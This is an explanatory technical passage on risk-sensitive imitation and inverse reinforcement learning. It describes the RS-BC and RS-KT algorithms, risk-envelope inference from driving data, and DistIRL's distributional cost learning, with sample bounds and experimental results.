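π(a | s,t,k) = P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, Kₜ = k | π_E) / P(sₜ = s, Kₜ = k | π_E)

Lazzati and Metelli prove by induction that this policy has exactly the expert's distribution of total cost. At the first step, both policies start in the same state with a running cost of zero. If state and running cost have the same joint distribution under both policies at some step, the formula ensures that state, running cost and action do too. The state and action determine the cost of the step and the probabilities of the next state, so the joint distribution of state and running cost also matches at the next step.

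The learned policy matches the expert's return distribution without copying all of the expert's behaviour. Suppose traffic and roadworks each lower the return by 1, and the expert then takes one road after traffic and another after roadworks, neither of which affects the return. The learned policy takes each road as often as the expert does, but its choice does not depend on what caused the delay.

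In the worst case, each history has its own running cost, so remembering the running cost amounts to remembering the whole history. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round the cost of each step to a grid of width b, which leaves at most T/b + 1 possible running costs. Rounding changes a step's cost by at most b/2 and a run's total by at most Tb/2. The learner matches the expert's rounded totals exactly, so the error is at most Tb/2 from rounding the learner's costs plus Tb/2 from rounding the expert's, or Tb altogether. With five steps and b = 0.05, there are 101 possible running costs, and the error is at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5.

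### RS-BC and RS-KT

Their first algorithm, risk-sensitive behaviour cloning (RS-BC), estimates this policy by counting. For each time step, state and rounded running cost, it computes the share of recordings in which the expert took each action. If a combination never occurs in the recordings, RS-BC gives every action equal probability. RS-BC needs no practice runs and no model of the environment, and it does not need the full cost function if each recording lists the costs the expert incurred.

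The second algorithm, RS-KT, is for learners that know the transition probabilities:

1. Round the costs and compute the total of every recording, which gives an estimate of the expert's distribution.
2. Find the policy, among those that track the rounded running cost, whose distribution is closest to this estimate.

The second step is a linear program. Its variables measure how often the policy visits each combination of time step, state, cost so far and action, and they satisfy flow constraints like those used to derive GAIL. The distribution of the total cost is linear in these variables, and the Wasserstein distance can also be expressed linearly by adding a few more.

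The table shows how many demonstrations are enough to keep the error at or below ε with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Lazzati and Metelli take the bound for ordinary cloning from Foster and colleagues, and it applies only to the expected return.

| Method | Demonstrations | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | \|S\| \|A\| T³/ε² | 4 times as many |
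| RS-BC | \|S\| \|A\| T⁶/ε³ | 8 times as many |
| RS-KT | T²/ε² | 4 times as many |

RS-BC has an extra factor of 1/ε because a smaller error requires a finer grid, which means the recordings must cover more running costs. Lazzati and Metelli suspect this factor is unavoidable but have not proved it. The factor T⁶ may be larger than necessary.

RS-KT's bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, because the demonstrations are only used to estimate the distribution of a single number, the total cost. The steps of the proof give 8(T²/ε²) log(2/δ) demonstrations for a success probability of 1 − δ, although its last line has 2 in place of 8. For an error of one tenth of the largest possible total cost and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,000 demonstrations. However, if two routes have the same distribution of costs, RS-KT may take either one, regardless of which one the expert prefers.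 If the assumed cost function is wrong, RS-KT could therefore behave unlike the expert, whereas RS-BC would still copy the expert's actions.

### Simulations on small random problems

Lazzati and Metelli compared both algorithms with ordinary cloning and with MIMIC-MD, an imitation method that is given the transition probabilities but trains a Markovian policy. They generated 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps, each with a random expert. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's distribution. The expert uses memory except in the last column, and the grid width is 0.05 except in the coarse-grid column, where it is 0.5.

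| Method | 20 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations | 10,000, coarse grid | 10,000, memoryless expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.010 |
| Cloning | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.003 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.005 |

With a fine grid, the two new algorithms kept improving as the data grew, while the Markovian methods stopped improving at an error of 0.068. That is only about 1.4% of the range of possible totals, so for a randomly generated expert the lack of memory does much less harm than in the traffic example. The lack of memory mattered more in runs of 20 steps. If the expert has no memory, ordinary cloning is the best choice, since it has fewer probabilities to estimate and needs no cost function.

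The coarse grid hurt RS-KT much more than RS-BC. RS-BC imitates the expert's actions and uses the running cost only as additional information, whereas RS-KT chooses its policy entirely by the rounded totals.

RS-KT's advantage should appear in large environments. With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC's error was 0.169 after 20 demonstrations and still 0.166 after 10,000, and cloning did no better. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT at this size because its linear program would have needed about 750,000 variables. They measured only the error of its first step, which fell from 0.169 to 0.008. Apart from rounding, the final policy's error would be at most twice the first step's error.

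### When the expert's cost is unknown

For a learner that does not know the cost function, Lazzati and Metelli propose to match the distribution of total cost under every possible cost function:

minimise over π: max over c of W(C_π, C_E)

About |S| |A| T³/ε² demonstrations are provably enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under all cost functions at once. If the learner also knew the transition probabilities and could solve the resulting optimisation problem, its error would be at most 2ε. Nobody has a practical way to solve that problem. The policy can no longer condition on a single running cost, because each candidate cost function produces a different one.

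In a middle case, the true cost function is unknown but belongs to a short list of d candidates. The policy then tracks d running costs, one for each candidate. The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs grows only with log d, but the size of its linear program grows exponentially with d. With three candidates, five steps and b = 0.05, there are about a million combinations of running costs for each state. The number of demonstrations RS-BC needs also grows exponentially with d.

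All the simulations use small, randomly generated problems, and Lazzati and Metelli leave continuous environments and real data to future work. A robot with joint angles and torques, for example, would need a neural network in place of the counts. RS-KT also needs known transition probabilities, and Lazzati and Metelli leave open how to replace these with practice runs, which GAIL already uses.

### Inferring the expert's attitude to risk

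Copying the return distribution reproduces the effect of the expert's attitude to risk in one environment, but inferring that attitude could also predict what the expert would do in others. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) assume that the expert minimises some measure of risk, and they infer which one. Their paper, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extends a method that Majumdar and colleagues published earlier that year.

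Their model allows for uncertainty about probabilities as well as outcomes. They illustrate the difference with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mix. If a red ball pays $10, most people prefer to draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it if a black ball pays instead. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both choices, but a range of estimates does. Someone who thinks the share of red balls is between 40% and 60%, and who judges each bet by the least favourable share, values either bet at $4 on the second urn and $5 on the first.

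Singh and colleagues describe the expert by such a set 𝒫 of probabilities, which they call the risk envelope. If outcome i has cost Cᵢ, the expert rates the risk as

R(C) = max over q in 𝒫 of Σᵢ qᵢ Cᵢ

An expert whose set contains only the true probabilities p is risk-neutral, and one whose set contains all possible probabilities considers only the worst case. CVaR lies in between, because its set contains only probabilities q with each qᵢ at most pᵢ/α. Risk measures of this form are called *coherent*, and they are exactly the ones that satisfy four axioms. One axiom is that if a cost is at least as high as another in every outcome, its risk must be at least as high too.

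We can infer part of the set from a single choice. Suppose a driver chooses a gap of u metres to the car ahead, between 0 and 10. The cost is u² if the other car keeps going and (10 − u)² if it brakes, which happens with probability 0.1. For a braking probability of q, the best gap is 10q, so a risk-neutral driver keeps 1 metre. If a driver keeps 3 metres, the highest braking probability in that driver's set must be 0.3, since a higher one would make a larger gap worthwhile. This driver behaves like someone who minimises CVaR at α = 1/3.

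With more outcomes, each observed choice rules out part of the space of probabilities, and a linear program finds the boundary. The remaining set always contains the expert's true set. In a simulated system with three possible disturbances, it came close to the true set after about 20 demonstrations. Singh and colleagues also prove that the method predicts the expert's choices exactly, given unlimited demonstrations covering all states and a cost function that is strictly convex in the action and meets some technical conditions.

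The example assumes that we know the driver's costs. If we don't, we can't tell this driver from a risk-neutral one for whom the cost of braking counts 3.9 times as much, because both would keep 3 metres. Only the product of an outcome's probability and its weight in the cost affects the choice. To separate the two, the data must include situations in which the same feature of the cost appears in several outcomes. Singh and colleagues treat each product as one unknown, which keeps the problem linear, and then estimate the weights and probabilities from sums of these products. The separation is approximate because the linear program does not require its solution to factor into a single set of weights and probabilities. In a test with three features and 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights were close to the true ones.

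Majumdar and colleagues model driving as a series of decisions in which the driver first prepares by moving to a position from which recovery will be easy, then reacts once the other car has acted. The recordings show only the reaction to what the other car did, so their method has to infer how the driver would have reacted to its other possible actions. Singh and colleagues found this intractable for drivers who look several manoeuvres ahead. For that case, they choose the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and find the face positions and cost weights that make the recorded driving most likely. They assume that the driver picks from a finite list of plans, with a probability that falls exponentially as a plan's risk rises. This version no longer guarantees that the estimate contains the true set.

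They tested it with ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the other car did nothing, accelerated or braked (probability 0.3 each), or changed lanes (probability 0.1). One minute of driving per person was enough to reproduce styles from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. The model also predicted the participants' driving better than one that assumed they minimised expected cost, especially when a collision was possible. However, the method relies on a known model of how the cars move and a short list of what can go wrong.

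### Learning a distribution of rewards

The methods described so far assign a fixed cost to each state and action. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces DistIRL, which treats the cost as random. For example, the same grip on a fragile object sometimes breaks it. DistIRL uses only the recordings to learn a policy and a cost distribution for every state-action pair.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for costs under which the expert's mean is no worse than the learner's. DistIRL extends this comparison to the whole distribution through *first-order stochastic dominance*. In terms of costs, the expert dominates the learner if, for every threshold z, the expert's total is no more likely to exceed z than the learner's. Anyone who prefers lower costs would then choose the expert's distribution, whatever their attitude to risk. The violation of dominance is

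V(π,c) = ∫ [ P(C_E > z) − P(C_π > z) ]₊ dz

where only positive differences count, as in the formula for CVaR. An equivalent calculation sorts the runs of both policies by cost, pairs them by rank and averages the amounts by which the expert's run costs more. Suppose the expert's totals are the ten drives from the start of this section, and the learner has nine runs at 2 and one at 22. The means are equal, so a comparison of averages finds nothing wrong. But the expert's drives at 3, 3, 4 and 7 each cost more than the learner's run of the same rank, so the violation is (1 + 1 + 2 + 5)/10 = 0.9. The Wasserstein distance also counts the ranks at which the learner's run costs more, which gives 1.8.

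The full objective is

max over π, min over c: V(π,c) + H(π) + ψ(c)

Here ψ is the KL divergence between the learned cost distribution and a *prior*, a distribution chosen in advance. Training adjusts the policy to outperform the expert at some rank, and adjusts the learned costs to prevent this.

Taken literally, this objective has a trivial solution. If the cost has its prior distribution for every state and action, then the expert and the learner have the same distribution of total cost in runs of equal length. Both V and ψ are then zero, their lowest possible value. This is true for every policy, so only the entropy term distinguishes between policies, and it favours the most random one. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has a safeguard against this. Unlike V, which cannot fall below zero, its difference in means becomes negative when the costs favour the expert, so costs that separate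 the two policies score better than uninformative ones.

In practice, DistIRL does not solve the objective exactly. It alternates three updates:

1. A network learns the distribution of future costs, represented by 200 quantiles.
2. The policy takes a step to lower CVaR₀.₀₅(C_π) − βH(π).
3. The cost distribution takes a step to lower V plus the penalty for leaving the prior.

The second update uses CVaR in place of V because V depends on the ranks at which the learner currently beats the expert, which makes it hard to optimise directly. A distribution that dominates another has a CVaR at least as good at every α, but a better CVaR at one α does not prove dominance. The user chooses the level 0.05, and the method does not infer it from the expert. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the gradient of the cost update shrinks towards zero on average, but the trivial solution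 also meets this condition.

Because the method never runs the learner, it estimates the learner's totals by taking the recorded states and replacing the recorded actions with the learner's. The estimates therefore leave out states that the learner would reach only through its own mistakes, which is also the weakness of behavioural cloning.

### DistIRL's results

The control experiments add random penalties like those described earlier to HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. HalfCheetah, for example, loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step above a speed limit. The experts learned with a CVaR objective, and each method received ten demonstrations. The table gives average scores over five seeds, and higher is better. ValueDICE and Offline ML-IRL also learn from stored data, but are based on expected reward.

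| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 ± 59 | 886 ± 1 | 1,526 ± 148 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 ± 281 | 346 ± 1 | 1,321 ± 26 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 ± 78 | 260 ± 10 | 798 ± 311 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 ± 231 | 192 ± 56 | 240 ± 50 |
| Expert | 3,540 ± 44 | 892 ± 3 | 1,478 ± 200 |

DistIRL came close to the expert on all three robots. (The paper's appendix lists DistIRL's HalfCheetah score as 3,540, which is the expert's score here.) Offline ML-IRL was at a disadvantage because its model of the environment came from data collected under risk-neutral rewards. The comparison did not include GAIL, which needs practice runs, or RAIL and RS-GAIL.

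These scores are averages, so they do not show how the worst runs compare. On HalfCheetah, DistIRL learned a return distribution close to the expert's in mean, variance and higher moments. A test of the method's parts on HalfCheetah supports the use of dominance. On a scale from 0 for the worst variant to 1 for the best, the full method scored 1.00, and a version with mean matching instead of dominance scored 0.22.

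Performance drops when the chosen risk measure is far from the expert's. On HalfCheetah, raising α from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the score only from 3,540 to 3,384, but a nearly risk-neutral α of 0.9 gave 2,851, with large differences between seeds. With a measure that favours risk, the scores were 1,755 and 445. A user therefore needs a rough idea of how cautious the expert is. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

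One of two other experiments on the learned rewards used a small grid with two goals, one with a reliable reward and one with a highly variable reward. A risk-averse expert chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs, and DistIRL correctly assigned a high variance to the other goal's reward. But a lower average reward at that goal would explain the same choices, so the result depends on assuming that the expert avoids risk.

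The second experiment used recordings of mice that explored an arena while researchers measured their dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. DistIRL inferred rewards from the behaviour alone, and their averages had a correlation of about 0.3 with the dopamine signal. A skewed family of distributions fitted the signal better than a symmetric one, so the user's choice of family also affects the results.

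### What each method needs and returns

The table compares these methods with RS-GAIL. All of them also need the expert's recordings.

| Method | Knowledge of costs | Knowledge of the environment | Attitude to risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-GAIL | None | Practice runs | User sets α and λ | Memoryless policy |
| RS-BC | Costs of the recorded steps | None | Copied through the distribution | Policy that tracks its running cost |
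| RS-KT | Full cost function | Transition probabilities | Copied through the distribution | Policy that tracks its running cost |
| Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning | Cost function or its features | Model of the motion and list of disturbances | Inferred | Risk envelope and cost weights |
| DistIRL | Prior and family of distributions | None | User sets the risk measure | Cost distributions and a memoryless policy |

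RS-BC suits tasks in which the recordings include the costs, such as an investor's gains and losses, and the number of situations is small. The method of Singh and colleagues suits predicting how a particular person will react to danger, because it is the only one of the five that estimates the person's attitude to risk separately from the costs. DistIRL has been shown to work on simulated robots from recordings alone, but its policy depends only on the current state, so the second objection to RAIL and RS-GAIL also applies to it. It can't distinguish an expert who drives more cautiously after a costly delay from one who varies at random. Tracking the running cost would fix this, but DistIRL's costs change throughout training, so the running cost of every recording would change too.
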